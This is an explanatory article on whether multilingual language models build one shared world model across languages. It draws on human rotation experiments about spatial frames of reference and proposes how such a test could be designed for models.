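# Do Multilingual Language Models Hold One World Model or Several, and Does Their Behavior Stay the Same Across Languages?

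## Multilingual models and what "one world model" would mean

A multilingual language model is a program that reads and writes many languages with one set of learned numbers, called its weights. The models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are all multilingual. The same weights process Malayalam and English, although most of the training text is usually English. One question is whether such a model builds the same internal picture of a situation when it reads about it in two languages. Another is whether it behaves the same way in both, since it might give different answers or decline different requests depending on the user's language.

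A simple scene illustrates both questions. A cup stands north of a plate on a table, and a person facing west sees the cup to the right of the plate. A model reads a description of the scene in English or French and has to say where the cup is.

### From text to the next word

Before the model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (whole words, fragments of words or single bytes) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the report on an open model from Swiss public institutions, describes a list of 131,072 entries. A sentence that takes seven tokens in English may take twice as many in a language the list covers poorly. The model's developers compared four tokenizers on 55 languages and chose the one with the most even token counts across languages. Even so, descriptions of the cup in two languages will rarely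 line up token by token.

The model turns each token into a long row of numbers and passes the rows through a stack of layers. The smaller Apertus model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token; the larger has 80 layers and 8,192. Within each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step transforms each token's row separately. The numbers a model computes at a given layer for a given text are its activations. In "the cup is north of the plate", the activations at "plate" can also carry information about the cup, because attention has brought it there.

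After the last layer, the model converts the final activations into a score for every token in the list, and the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model therefore produces an answer about the cup one token at a time, and whatever it has computed about the scene must be encoded somewhere in the activations as it does so.

### Pretraining, safety training and the share of English

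Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and its command of language. The model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, four of which were pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens.

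Post-training follows pretraining and uses far less data. For the second generation of the Swiss model, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning on example conversations, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and training on pairs of better and worse replies. Another stage aligned the smaller model with a published charter of values. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and follow its developer's rules of conduct. The material used in pretraining and post-training can overlap. The K2 Team converted millions of chat conversations into plain text for pretraining, drawing on a pool that includes conversations about safety.

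Text in languages other than English makes up roughly 7 percent of the K2-Horizon pretraining mix and covers 17 languages. Nearly all of the rest is English text, code and mathematics. The non-English text is unevenly divided among languages. The team prepared about 753 billion tokens of French, but 17 billion for Bengali, Urdu, Malayalam and Filipino combined.

Figures like these are rare. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases and found only two that met its criterion for disclosing the languages in the pretraining data. Meta's Llama 2 met it, but the later Llama 3.1 did not. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) instead estimated the language mix by having each model generate 100,000 sequences from only a start marker and counting the languages in the output. English made up 92.3 percent of the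 output for Llama 3.1, 74.9 percent for Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 3, where Chinese made up most of the remainder. English made up 43 percent of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. For Llama 2, whose developers reported 89.7 percent English, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the published one (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes), which supports the order of the languages more than the exact percentages.

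*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) attributes the imbalance to the abundance, variety and quality of English text on the web, and to developers who prioritize English performance because so many applications are in English. Developers can choose a different mix, as with the first Apertus models, which drew about 40 percent of their pretraining data from languages other than English, 1,811 languages in all.

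Even there, post-training was narrower, covering 149 languages. The K2 Team removed the non-English part of one large collection of instruction data before using it. A model can thus learn to read a language in pretraining but be trained on little or no text in that language when it learns how to behave.

### A definition that an experiment can check

People have used "world model" for anything from common sense to a full simulator that predicts the results of actions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a narrower definition. Informally, a world model consists of internal states that represent how things are in the world and that the network uses to produce its answer, whether or not it simulates anything.

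In simplified notation, let s be a scene and φ(s) the feature of interest, here the bearing of the cup from the plate. Let h(s) be the activations at some layer once the model has read a description of s. The layer contains a model of that feature if some simple function g satisfies

g(h(s)) = φ(s)

for all scenes, or nearly all. In an experiment, g is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, and it is usually no more than a weighted sum. The insistence on simplicity matters a good deal. A sufficiently complicated g could work out the cup's position by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

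Two further conditions keep the definition from being trivial. The first is that an equally simple function must not already succeed on the raw input. If the prompt contains the word "north", for example, a probe that finds "north" in the activations may have detected only the word. A better test would use the prompt "The plate is south of the spoon, and the spoon is south of the cup", which implies that the cup is north of the plate without containing the word "north".

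The second condition is that the model uses the information, because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its output. To test this, a researcher alters the activations so that the probe reads "south" and checks whether the model's answer changes to match.

Correct answers alone do not meet this standard. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and that it would be odd to say such a program had a model of the game. But a world model can be tiny. In one of their examples, a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Researchers disagree about how far such states extend in large language models. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites studies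 that found game positions and geographic coordinates in activations, and others in which models failed at multi-step causal reasoning or lost track of a changing situation.

The definition doesn't mention languages, but it is simple to extend. Let h(s, L) be the activations after the model reads about scene s in language L. The model has one world model, at least for the positions of cups, if a probe fitted only on English prompts also reads the cup's bearing correctly from French and Malayalam prompts, and if altering the state that the probe reads changes the answers in all three languages. It has several if each language needs its own probe and a change that works in one language does nothing in another.

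### Four hypotheses

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, distinguish three possibilities. A model might operate in a space centered on English (or whichever language dominated pretraining), a language-neutral space, or a space that depends on the input language. Their experiments favor the English-centered space. A model could also combine shared and separate parts, using the same mechanisms to work out a scene in every language but storing facts separately for each language and answering with different habits in each.

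On any of these views, the first and last layers have to differ between languages, because French and English prompts and answers are made of different tokens. The views differ on the layers in between.

| Hypothesis | Prediction for internal states | Prediction for answers |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | A probe fitted in any language reads the cup's position in all the others, and no language sits at the center | The same position in every language, apart from failures to understand the prompt |
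| One shared but English-centered model | The probe carries over, but French and Malayalam activations lie closer to English than to each other | Mostly the same, with errors that lean toward English usage, such as "right" where speakers would use a compass bearing |
| Shared middle layers with language-specific stores of facts and habits | The cup's position carries over; the name of its maker, if only French text mentions it, does not | Agreement on where the cup is, disagreement on some facts and on the preferred wording |
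| Largely separate models | Each language needs its own probe, and a state copied from a French run into an English one has no orderly effect | Agreement only where the training text in each language supports it; correcting an error in English leaves the same error in French |

A probe that works across languages is evidence against largely separate models, but it does not distinguish among the other three possibilities. To tell a neutral space from an English-centered one, researchers have to measure where the languages lie relative to one another, or find cases in which English usage would push the model toward a wrong answer. To detect separate stores, they have to test facts that the model could have learned in only one language.

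Different hypotheses may hold for different languages in the same model. French and English might share nearly everything while a low-resource language, one with little training text, stays partly separate. This seems at least as likely as a uniform answer, because developers divide the non-English training text so unevenly among languages. Sharing matters for safety training because what a model learns in English about harmful requests is much more likely to carry over to French if text in both languages produces the same internal states.

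### Why representation and behavior can come apart

A model's answer depends on both its internal state and what the later layers do with that state. The model can therefore have the same state for a question asked in two languages and still give different answers, or give the same answer from states that have nothing in common.

| | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared representation | One probe reads the cup's position from both prompts; the model answers "north" in English and "au nord" in French | One probe reads the cup's position from both prompts; the model answers "north" in English and "à droite" (to the right) in French |
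| Separate representations | Each language needs its own probe; the model still answers "north" and "au nord" | Each language needs its own probe; the model answers "north" in English and "au sud" (to the south) in French |

If the model's internal states are the same in both languages but its answers differ, both answers can be correct, since the person in the scene faces west. The model has only learned to describe the scene differently in each language. Behavior can differ in the same way. A model might represent a request as harmful in both languages but refuse only in English, because only English examples taught it to refuse requests it represents as harmful.

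A model trained only on English and another trained only on French would have no weights in common, yet they would agree on most questions about cups and plates because their training texts describe the same world. Matching answers are therefore weak evidence for a shared world model.

An experiment on causal reasoning gives a partial example of a model that shares internal states across languages but behaves differently in them. In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 three-step chains of events in matched English and Chinese versions, such as a toaster heating, bread toasting and an aroma spreading. They presented each chain in forward and reversed order and asked for the final result. Their main test model, a small version of Qwen, did worse when the chain departed from the usual Chinese cause-first order, and its performance fell further in Chinese.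 It also gave more attention to subjects in Chinese and to verbs in English. Yet when the model answered correctly, its activations were highly similar across the two languages. This comparison leaves out the errors, so it cannot show whether the model also reached a shared state in the Chinese cases it got wrong.

### Linguistic relativity, and where the comparison stops

The same question about people is much older. Linguistic relativity is the idea that the language people speak affects how they think. It is often called the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, after the linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. Later scholars drew the now standard distinction between its strong and weak forms. In the strong form, language determines thought, so someone whose language had no word for "left" could not think of a cup as being to the left of a plate. In the weak form, language influences thought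 by making some ways of noticing and remembering more habitual, while leaving others available. Wang and colleagues describe the strong form as widely rejected and the weak form as having substantial experimental support. Spatial language is useful for studying such effects because languages differ in whether speakers usually locate a cup by a viewer's left and right, by the parts of a nearby object, or by fixed bearings such as north.

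For language models, the strong form would mean that the input language determines which distinctions a model can represent at all, which is close to the hypothesis of largely separate world models. The weak form would mean that the input language shifts the model's defaults, which would fit well with a shared world model and answers that tend to differ by language.

The comparison with humans has a limit, however. A child sees and handles cups before learning any word for them, and a psychologist can test an adult without words, for instance by having them rearrange objects on a table. A model trained only on text has no thought before or outside that text. In one sense, language therefore shapes everything in the model, and it is trivially true that language shapes its thought. Training on images reduces this dependence somewhat, but Xu and colleagues, for example, added images and sound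 to a model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text.

Researchers can still test whether changing the input language, with the weights held fixed, changes the states the model computes or how it uses them. In that respect, a multilingual model is more like one bilingual person tested in each language than like two communities that speak different languages.

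## What rotation experiments found about language and spatial thinking in people

Where an English speaker would usually say that a cup is "to the right of" a plate, a speaker of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, would say that it is "downhill" of the plate, even on a level table. Since the early 1990s, linguists and psychologists have asked whether this difference extends to how people remember and reason about space. Their main tool is the rotation task, in which someone memorizes an arrangement, turns around and rebuilds it.

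### Three frames of reference

A frame of reference is the coordinate system a speaker uses to say where one thing is relative to another. *Can language restructure cognition?* (Majid, Bowerman and colleagues, 2004) describes three. The relative frame uses a viewer's position, as in "the fork is to the left of the spoon". The intrinsic frame uses the parts of the reference object, as in "at the front of the truck". The absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north or uphill.

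A relative description involves the fork, the spoon and a viewer, while an intrinsic description involves only the fork and a reference object. Some everyday phrases are easy to misclassify. "The fork is in front of me" is intrinsic, because the speaker is the reference object and has a front. "The fork is in front of the spoon" is relative, because the viewer's position determines which side of the spoon counts as its front.

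When something turns, a description can become false in one frame of reference but stay true in another. Suppose a toy truck faces north on a table, a cup stands just north of it, and the viewer faces west. The table below follows the analysis in *Returning the tables* (Levinson, Kita and colleagues, 2002).

| Description | Frame | Viewer walks to the other side of the table | Truck turns around on the spot | Whole table turns halfway around |
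|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The cup is to the right of the truck" | Relative | False | True | False |
| "The cup is at the front of the truck" | Intrinsic | True | False | True |
| "The cup is north of the truck" | Absolute | True | True | False |

People cannot convert a memory from one frame of reference to another without extra information. Someone who remembers only that the cup was to the right of the truck cannot work out later that it was to the north, unless they also remember which way they were facing. Levinson and colleagues base much of their argument that language influences spatial thinking on this point. People whose language uses fixed bearings to describe where objects are have to note the bearings when they see a scene, or they will be unable to describe it afterwards. They have to keep track of direction all the time, including indoors and far from home. One Tzeltal speaker,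 facing an unfamiliar sink at night in a strange city, asked another whether the hot tap was the uphill or the downhill one.

Languages differ in which frames their speakers use to describe where small objects are. English and Dutch speakers use the relative and intrinsic frames for objects on a table and keep north and south for geography. Speakers of Mopan, a Mayan language of Belize, rely on the intrinsic frame. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, are reputed to use only the absolute frame, so that they would warn someone of an ant on "your south leg". Bohnemeyer, Danziger and colleagues note in *Reference frames in language and cognition* that this claim holds only for the left–right axis.

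To find out which frame a community prefers, researchers usually seat two people side by side with a screen between them and give each the same set of photographs. One person describes a photograph, for example of a toy man beside a toy tree, and the other has to find it.

### How the rotation tasks work

In the best-known task, animals in a row, the experimenter lines up three toy animals from a set of four, all facing the person's left or right. The person studies the row for as long as they like. The experimenter then removes it, waits 30 seconds, leads the person to a second table where they face the opposite way, and hands them all four animals to rebuild the row. The instructions contain no words for directions. If the animals first faced north, to the person's right, the person can now point them right again, which preserves the relative direction, or north again, which is now to the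 left. Each person does this five times.

In each of the eight trials of the chips task, the person sees a card with a large dot and a small one. After the same delay and half-turn, they choose the matching card from four laid out in different orientations. Someone who remembers the small dot as "on the left" picks a different card from someone who remembers it as "on the north side".

The maze task tests memory for movement. The experimenter walks a toy man along a path of two or three straight segments, and the person then turns around and finds the path on a printed maze. The maze contains one route that matches the man's turns from the person's own viewpoint and another that matches the compass directions he walked.

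The transitive inference task requires reasoning as well as memory. The person sees a cone and a cube on the first table, turns to the second and sees the cube with a cylinder, then returns to the first, where the cone stands alone, and has to place the cylinder where it belongs. They can do this by chaining body-based relations (the cube is to the right of the cone, the cylinder to the right of the cube) or bearings (the cube is south of the cone, the cylinder further south). The side they choose shows which they used. The intrinsic frame does not support this kind of chain. If Abel is at Beth's left and Beth is at Cain's left, Abel need not be at Cain's left, since the three may face different ways.

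### The match between speech and memory

Dutch speakers mostly gave relative answers in these tasks, and Tzeltal speakers mostly gave absolute ones. The Tzeltal answers were somewhat less uniform, but in the chips task more than 80 percent of the Tzeltal speakers chose consistently by bearing, with "consistently" defined as in six of the eight trials.

Majid and colleagues report the same match in ten communities. Speakers of seven languages that favor the absolute frame used fixed bearings to answer: Guugu Yimithirr and Arrernte in Australia, Hai//om in Namibia, Tzeltal in Mexico, Longgu in the Solomon Islands, Belhare in Nepal and Balinese in Indonesia. Speakers of Dutch, Japanese and Yukatek, which like Tzeltal is a Mayan language of Mexico, used left and right.

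The correlation across ten communities could have causes other than language, such as whether people live in cities or villages. In this sample, urban communities use the relative frame and rural ones mostly use the absolute frame. Majid and colleagues reply that literacy, the most likely link, did not predict people's answers within communities, with one exception, and that the Yukatek speakers were rural but used the relative frame. Newer Yukatek studies weaken the second reply. Bohnemeyer and colleagues include them, and the supplement to their article lists geocentric answers, which keep the direction fixed to the surroundings, in 85 percent of trials for one group and 78 percent for another. Without Yukatek, the only relative communities among the ten are the Dutch and the Japanese, both urban and industrial. The original argument still has some support, because Levinson and colleagues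 also found relative answers on some tasks among speakers of Kgalagadi, a language of rural Botswana.

Gestures provide independent evidence because speakers make them without being given a spatial task. A Guugu Yimithirr speaker told the story of a capsizing boat twice, two years apart, and his gestures kept the same compass directions both times, including the boat's roll to the west. English speakers describing something that moves from left to right typically move a hand to the right, whichever way they are facing. It is hard to attribute these habits to speakers guessing what an experimenter wants, but they do not show whether language shaped the habit or both grew out of the same way of life.

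### Changing the room instead of the language

In *Turning the tables*, Li and Gleitman (2002) tried to separate the effect of language from the effect of the test setting. The Tzeltal speakers had done the task outdoors, beside a house on a hillside, and the Dutch speakers had done it in a laboratory. If the setting mattered, speakers of a single language should switch frames of reference when the setting changed, so Li and Gleitman tested University of Pennsylvania students who spoke only English.

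They first checked how such students talk about small objects by having four pairs describe photographs of a toy girl and an umbrella. The descriptions were 82 percent relative, 18 percent intrinsic and 0 percent absolute, much like those of Dutch and Japanese speakers.

Forty other students then rebuilt rows of toy animals after turning around on a swivel chair, with the instruction "Make it the same". Ten sat in a bare room with the blinds down, ten in the same room with the blinds up and the university library in view, and twenty on a lawn among buildings. With the blinds down, nearly everyone answered relatively. In the other two settings, roughly half the students kept left and right and half kept the bearing, and most used the same solution across the five trials. The outdoor group differed reliably from the blinds-down group (P = 0.035). If the setting had no effect, a difference at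 least this large would arise by chance about 3.5 percent of the time. The difference between the blinds-up and blinds-down groups fell just short of significance at the usual 5 percent threshold (P = 0.056).

Another forty students did the task with a pair of toy ducks on a paper lake added to each table. For half the students, the ducks always stood on the right. For the other half, they always stood at the south end, which was on the right at the first table and on the left at the second. The experimenter never mentioned the ducks. The first group answered like the Dutch speakers and the second like the Tzeltal speakers (P = 0.003).

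Li and Gleitman argue that people everywhere can solve these tasks relative either to their own bodies or to their surroundings, and that they choose based on the cues available. They cite experiments on creatures without language. Rats in a maze return to the same place when there are good landmarks and repeat the same turn when there are none. Nine-month-old babies who were turned around in an unfamiliar laboratory looked for an event on the same side of their body as before, but in their own homes they looked in the correct place.

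Li and Gleitman suggest that Dutch and Tzeltal speakers respond differently because "make it the same" is ambiguous, and people resolve it by guessing what the speaker means. Someone who hears "left" and "right" all day will guess that left and right matter. Language would then affect how people interpret an instruction, which is a much weaker effect than changing how they think. As for why speech habits differ, small communities that share a landscape can say "uphill" and expect others to understand, while strangers in a large city cannot. Manhattan is an exception, with its "uptown", "downtown" and "crosstown".

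### What the toy ducks showed

Levinson and colleagues first disputed the supposed difference in settings. The Tzeltal speakers had sat under a low veranda, and they gave similar answers in similar experiments indoors. The Arrernte speakers gave absolute answers in a room without windows.

They then tried to repeat the outdoor result. Twenty Dutch students did the task on a campus laid out along compass lines, with the city's tallest building to the east and the library to the north. They gave an average of 0.60 absolute answers out of five, compared with 0.55 for an earlier Dutch group indoors. On the maze task, the averages were 0.25 outdoors and 0.05 indoors. Neither difference was statistically significant.

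*Returning the tables* argues that Li and Gleitman made the purpose of the task too obvious. The Dutch students had to remember which three of four animals they had seen, and in what order, so it was less obvious that the task was about direction. The American students received only the three animals they needed. When they could see landmarks, 70 percent of them asked what "the same" meant, compared with 20 percent when the blinds were down. This explanation is plausible, but the replication changed both the participants and the procedure, so it does not show that a fourth animal would have changed the Americans' answers. *Returning the tables* also acknowledges in a footnote that the original Tzeltal group received only three animals, although Tzeltal speakers gave absolute answers in other tasks too.

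The duck result replicated, but a slightly heavier memory load undid it. Ten Dutch students who received three animals followed the ducks in an average of 3.8 out of five trials. Another ten, who had to choose three animals from four, followed the ducks in an average of only 1.0 and otherwise kept left and right.

Levinson and colleagues also argue that following the ducks is unrelated to the absolute frame, since a copy of a landmark does not normally appear on the next table. The students probably treated the ducks as part of the arrangement and remembered something like "the animals are walking toward the pond", which is an intrinsic description. When the students made a half-turn and the pond was at the south end of both tables, "toward the pond" and "south" led to the same row, so Li and Gleitman could not tell which description the students had used.

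To test whether students were keeping the animals' compass bearing or their relation to the pond, Levinson and colleagues placed the second table at 90 degrees to the first. Keeping the compass bearing then meant lining up the animals toward or away from oneself, while keeping their relation to the pond meant lining them up across the table. Ten students kept the relation to the pond in an average of 3.7 trials out of five. Most of the ten did so in at least three trials, but with so few people this majority could easily be chance (P = 0.11). The result becomes significant when the researchers include the ten students from the half-turn version, but this adds little support because those students' answers fit both possibilities.

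The intrinsic reading is still the better one, because English and Dutch speakers use intrinsic descriptions all the time and the students behaved almost identically after a quarter-turn and a half-turn. The duck experiment therefore shows how easily an incidental object can determine someone's answer, not that English speakers readily adopt an absolute frame. The outdoor result needs a separate explanation, because there was no pond on the lawn. Some students may have thought "north" and others "toward the library", and a half-turn cannot distinguish between them.

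### What people prefer and what they can do

The experiments described so far measure preference, because they allow more than one answer and record which one people choose. Two studies from 2011 measured ability, using tasks with only one right answer, and got apparently opposite results. Bohnemeyer and Levinson discuss both studies in *Framing Whorf*, a reply written from one side of the dispute.

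Li, Abarbanell, Gleitman and Papafragou (2011) ran new experiments with Tzeltal speakers. In one, a person memorized a card with two colored dots, carried it in a closed box to a second table while turning halfway around, and then picked the matching card. The right answer depended on the person's body when the box turned with them, and on the room when they kept it facing the same way in the room as they turned. Participants were told after each trial whether they were right. They did slightly better when the answer depended on their bodies, although Tzeltal hardly uses left and right for the positions of objects. In another experiment, longer paths hurt performance more when the right answer depended on the room.

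Bohnemeyer and Levinson accept that Tzeltal speakers can solve such problems but deny that doing so requires the relative frame. A person holding the box could remember that the red dot was near one hand, an intrinsic relation to the body that Tzeltal expresses easily. The body-based condition was also easier, because people can feel where their hands are but have to keep track of the room.

Telling a shape from its mirror image is a harder test for someone without the relative frame. When Levinson and Brown tried this in 1994, Dutch speakers managed it reliably, but only one of 16 Tzeltal speakers could do it after training, and 13 went on accepting mirror images as matches. Most of the Tzeltal speakers tested in the 1990s had little or no schooling, which may have contributed, since reading teaches people to tell mirror-image letters such as "b" and "d" apart.

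Haun and colleagues (2011) tried to train Hai//om speakers in Namibia and Dutch speakers to use each other's spatial frame of reference, and largely failed. When they raised the number of objects from three to eight, the Hai//om speakers relied even more on fixed bearings (the absolute frame), using them in nearly all of their answers. If people fall back on an easier, more natural frame when a task gets harder, the absolute frame seems to be that one for Hai//om speakers.

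These findings conflict less than they appear to. People can use information their language rarely expresses if a task rewards it and they can use their body as a shortcut. Otherwise, they return to their habitual frame of reference, and Li and Abarbanell's team also replicated the original Tzeltal preference. It is less clear how far practice could change this preference, since the training failed.

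The two sides also disagree about how people interpret the instruction "make it the same". Bohnemeyer and Levinson doubt that people try to work out what the experimenter intends. They argue that someone who moves a desk to the opposite wall and sets up the computer and phone "the same way" does not ask whether to preserve left and right or north and south. But most of the Pennsylvania students who could see landmarks did ask a question like this. The idea that participants guess the experimenter's intention therefore seems right for at least some of them, though it explains gestures and results under heavier memory loads less well.

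### Communities whose speech and memory do not match

The early studies mostly chose communities whose speakers clearly favored either the relative or the absolute frame. Bohnemeyer and colleagues collected results from eleven populations with no such preference. When these people describe small objects, they mainly use the intrinsic frame or mix all the frames, so their language doesn't clearly predict how they will remember an arrangement. Most of them still rebuilt arrangements by reference to their surroundings. The table gives a few of the results from the supplement, all from versions of the animals task and based on the direction in which people made the animals face.

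| Population | Descriptions: relative | Descriptions: geocentric | Memory: relative | Memory: geocentric | People in memory task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young speakers of a Negev Arabic dialect, Israel | 18.5% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 97.6% | 50 |
| Bashkir speakers, Russia | 23.9% | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 12 |
| Murrinhpatha speakers, Australia | 13.8% | 1.9% | 32.9% | 61.4% | 14 |
| Spanish speakers in rural Mexico | 36% | 16% | 43% | 57% | 16 |

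In the Negev, elderly speakers of the dialect make no left–right distinction and describe that axis by fixed directions. This way of speaking has changed within two generations. Speakers under thirty have acquired "left" and "right" and almost never use fixed directions when speaking, yet in the memory task they answer by fixed directions as consistently as their elders. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that current speech drives spatial memory. Perhaps younger speakers learn the older habit through gesture or other shared practices.

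Most memory answers were geocentric in nine of the eleven populations, and no population showed a general preference for relative ones. Bohnemeyer and colleagues consider whether people might have a weak inborn tendency to remember by surroundings, which some cultures override. An earlier comparison of great apes and young German children had suggested this. But an inborn tendency would not explain why the same people rarely talk that way, and speakers of Mopan and of Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, showed no clear preference for either frame across the tasks.

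The reported probability of such a lopsided pattern arising by chance (p < 0.002) needs some caution. The calculation treats "relative", "geocentric" and "neither" as equally likely outcomes for each population, but in several of the studies the researchers counted only relative and geocentric answers, so one of the two had to make up at least half. The pattern is still strong enough to limit the original claim. Speech predicts memory fairly well in communities with a strong relative or absolute habit, and much less well elsewhere.

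### People who speak two languages

Bilingual people, the closest human parallel to a multilingual model, allow a more direct test of whether the language in use sets the frame of reference. If it does, the same person should rebuild a row of animals differently after instructions in each language. In 2004, Majid and colleagues listed the effects of bilingualism as an open question.

The most relevant data come from Taiwan, where Lin (2017) found that people who spoke only Taiwanese Southern Min preferred geocentric frames in both speech and memory, while people who spoke only Mandarin preferred relative ones in both. A third group had learned Southern Min first, often from grandparents, and Mandarin before or at school. When speaking Mandarin, they used relative frames in 49 percent of descriptions and geocentric frames in about 32 percent, with some descriptions using more than one frame.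 This put them between the two monolingual groups. In the animals task, 26 of them gave geocentric answers in 60 percent of trials. They therefore still favored the frame of their first language in memory, even though they had partly adopted the Mandarin norm when speaking Mandarin.

Lin tested their speech only in Mandarin, so the study cannot show whether the same people would switch frames when they switched languages. Age is another problem, because nearly all Taiwanese who speak only Southern Min were born under Japanese rule, which ended in 1945. Older people differ from younger ones in schooling and way of life as well as language.

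Other results suggest that a second language influences the first. Across six Indigenous populations in Mexico and Central America, people who used Spanish more often also used more relative descriptions in their own language. Among Bashkir speakers, the number of Russian elements in someone's speech did not predict how they described a scene, but it was associated with their choices in the memory task. Both findings are correlational, and people who use more Spanish or Russian probably also differ from others in education and work.

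Studies of motion and color address a related question, whether language changes memory permanently or only helps while people silently put things into words. *Interactions Between Language and Mental Representations* (Ünal and Papafragou, 2016) reviews experiments in which English and Greek speakers watched moving figures. When they prepared to describe an event, each group looked at the parts that its language usually expresses. When they watched only to prepare for a memory test, the groups at first looked at the same things. Differences appeared later, as they tried to memorize the events, and disappeared if they had to repeat numbers aloud, which blocks inner speech. The differences remained when they tapped a rhythm, an equally demanding task without words. The two groups remembered the events equally well.

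Experiments on color found a similar result. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers tell two shades apart faster when the shades fall under different words. English speakers show no such advantage, and Russian speakers lose it when they do a verbal task at the same time. Such effects depend on language use during the task. Longer exposure to a language seems to matter too. Greek also treats light and dark blue as separate colors, and among Greek–English bilinguals in Britain, the brain's early response to a switch between the two varied with how long they had lived abroad.

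Rotation experiments rarely include a check of this kind. In the outdoor study by Levinson and colleagues, nothing prevented the Dutch students from repeating "heading left" to themselves during the 30-second delay.

### What a rotation test has to control

An item with two acceptable answers shows what people do by default. To show that they cannot do otherwise, researchers need an item that has one right answer and rules out shortcuts, like the hand on the box. Items with one right answer can also check comprehension. In the practice trials of the animals task, people rebuild the row without turning around, and someone who fails has not understood the task or cannot remember the row.

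Setting and schooling tend to vary with language, and testing more communities does not necessarily separate their effects. Pederson (1995) compared two Tamil-speaking groups in India that had access to the same vocabulary, but one usually used relative terms and the other absolute terms. The animals task showed no reliable difference between the groups. Another spatial task did show a difference, in the direction expected from their speech habits, but the relative group lived in a city and the absolute group in villages. A cleaner design tests the same bilingual person in the same room and changes only the language.

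The instruction "Make it the same" is deliberately ambiguous, since a word such as "left" or "north" would give away an answer. Small changes elsewhere in the task can therefore suggest an answer instead. When Li and Gleitman had ten students walk around a single table instead of turning to a second one, nine kept the original compass direction, even without landmarks outside. With Mopan speakers, the standard instructions produced mostly answers that fitted neither the relative nor the geocentric frame. The anthropologist Eve Danziger then told them to pay attention to where the animals were looking, and 53 percent of participants answered geocentrically. In a maze task, she had them draw the path before turning around, and 56 percent answered relatively. If she had run only one of the modified tasks, she might have wrongly concluded that the whole community preferred one frame.

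## How to build a rotation test for a language model

A language model has no body to turn, so the prompt has to describe both tables and the turn between them. An experimenter can show someone a row of toy animals without using any direction words, but a written scene has to specify where each toy stands, and the wording may favor one frame of reference. People also have to answer from memory because the first row is gone, while the model can attend to every word of the original description as it answers. The model's choice therefore shows how it interprets an instruction such as "the same way as before", and not necessarily how it stored the scene. Li and Gleitman suspected that how people interpreted the instruction explained most of the effect in human tests. Separating interpretation from storage in a model requires measuring its internal states.

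### Choosing the languages

The test needs to compare languages whose speakers prefer different frames of reference. Comparing English with Dutch would be of little use because speakers of both use left and right for objects on a table, so all four hypotheses predict much the same answers. But the languages with the clearest absolute preference have almost no text online. *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023), a Google collection of web documents in 419 languages up to August 2022, gives a rough idea of how much less text they have. The table shows its document counts beside the preferences that Majid and colleagues list for small objects.

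| Language | Preferred frame | Web documents |
|---|---|---|
| English | Relative | 1,838,712,272 |
| Dutch | Relative | 86,594,116 |
| Japanese | Relative | 21,818,123 |
| Tamil | Relative and absolute | 2,594,191 |
| Ewe (Ghana) | All three | 4,536 |
| Yukatek | Relative and intrinsic | 3,965 |
| Tzeltal | Absolute | 702 |
| Balinese | Absolute | 637 |

There are about 2.6 million English documents for each Tzeltal one. The small collections are also narrow. Every Balinese sentence that the auditors sampled came from the Bible, and they labeled the Tzeltal text "jw", presumably for Jehovah's Witnesses. *Tzeltal (tzh)*, a profile of the language's digital resources, lists another web corpus with 26 documents and 17,102 words. Australia's 2021 census counted only 810 native speakers of Guugu Yimithirr. If a model writing in Tzeltal never uses "downhill" to describe where a cup is, the most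 likely reason is that its training data contained almost no Tzeltal text about cups.

Tamil is a workable compromise, with over two million documents and speakers who use both the relative and the absolute frame. But its speakers don't share a single preference. Those who favored relative terms in Pederson's study lived in a city, and most written Tamil probably comes from cities too. Southern Min and Mandarin would make a closer pair, since Lin found opposite preferences among monolingual speakers of the two languages in Taiwan. But the shortage of text is again an obstacle, as Kudugunta and colleagues found just 2,285 Southern Min documents in Latin script.

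Researchers also disagree about how to label languages. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) present MentalMap, a spatial benchmark in eight languages that is probably the closest published template for a rotation test. They class Japanese, Mandarin and Korean as intrinsic and Arabic as absolute. But Majid and colleagues list Japanese as relative, Lin's Mandarin speakers preferred the relative frame, and young speakers of the Negev dialect of Arabic almost never use fixed directions when they talk. A label's reliability depends on the study of a particular community behind it, and researchers should write down what they expect in each language before running the test.

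Researchers who can train a model could also collect a few thousand tabletop descriptions from Tzeltal or Balinese speakers and continue training a small open model on them, keeping the test scenes out of that data. The same experiment would show whether a habit learned in one language changes the model's answers in others.

### Eliciting the model's own descriptions

The model may not have learned a community's preference, so the next step is to check whether its spatial language changes between, say, English and Tamil. The researcher shows it a photograph of a few objects and asks for a description that would let someone pick out that photograph from several similar ones. This task copies the matching game that linguists use with pairs of speakers, and it keeps direction words out of the input. For a model that accepts only text, a list of coordinates can replace the photograph.

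Native speakers then label each description's frame of reference as relative, intrinsic, absolute or mixed, without knowing which model wrote it. Two people should label the same sample independently, because phrases such as "in front of" can fit more than one frame.

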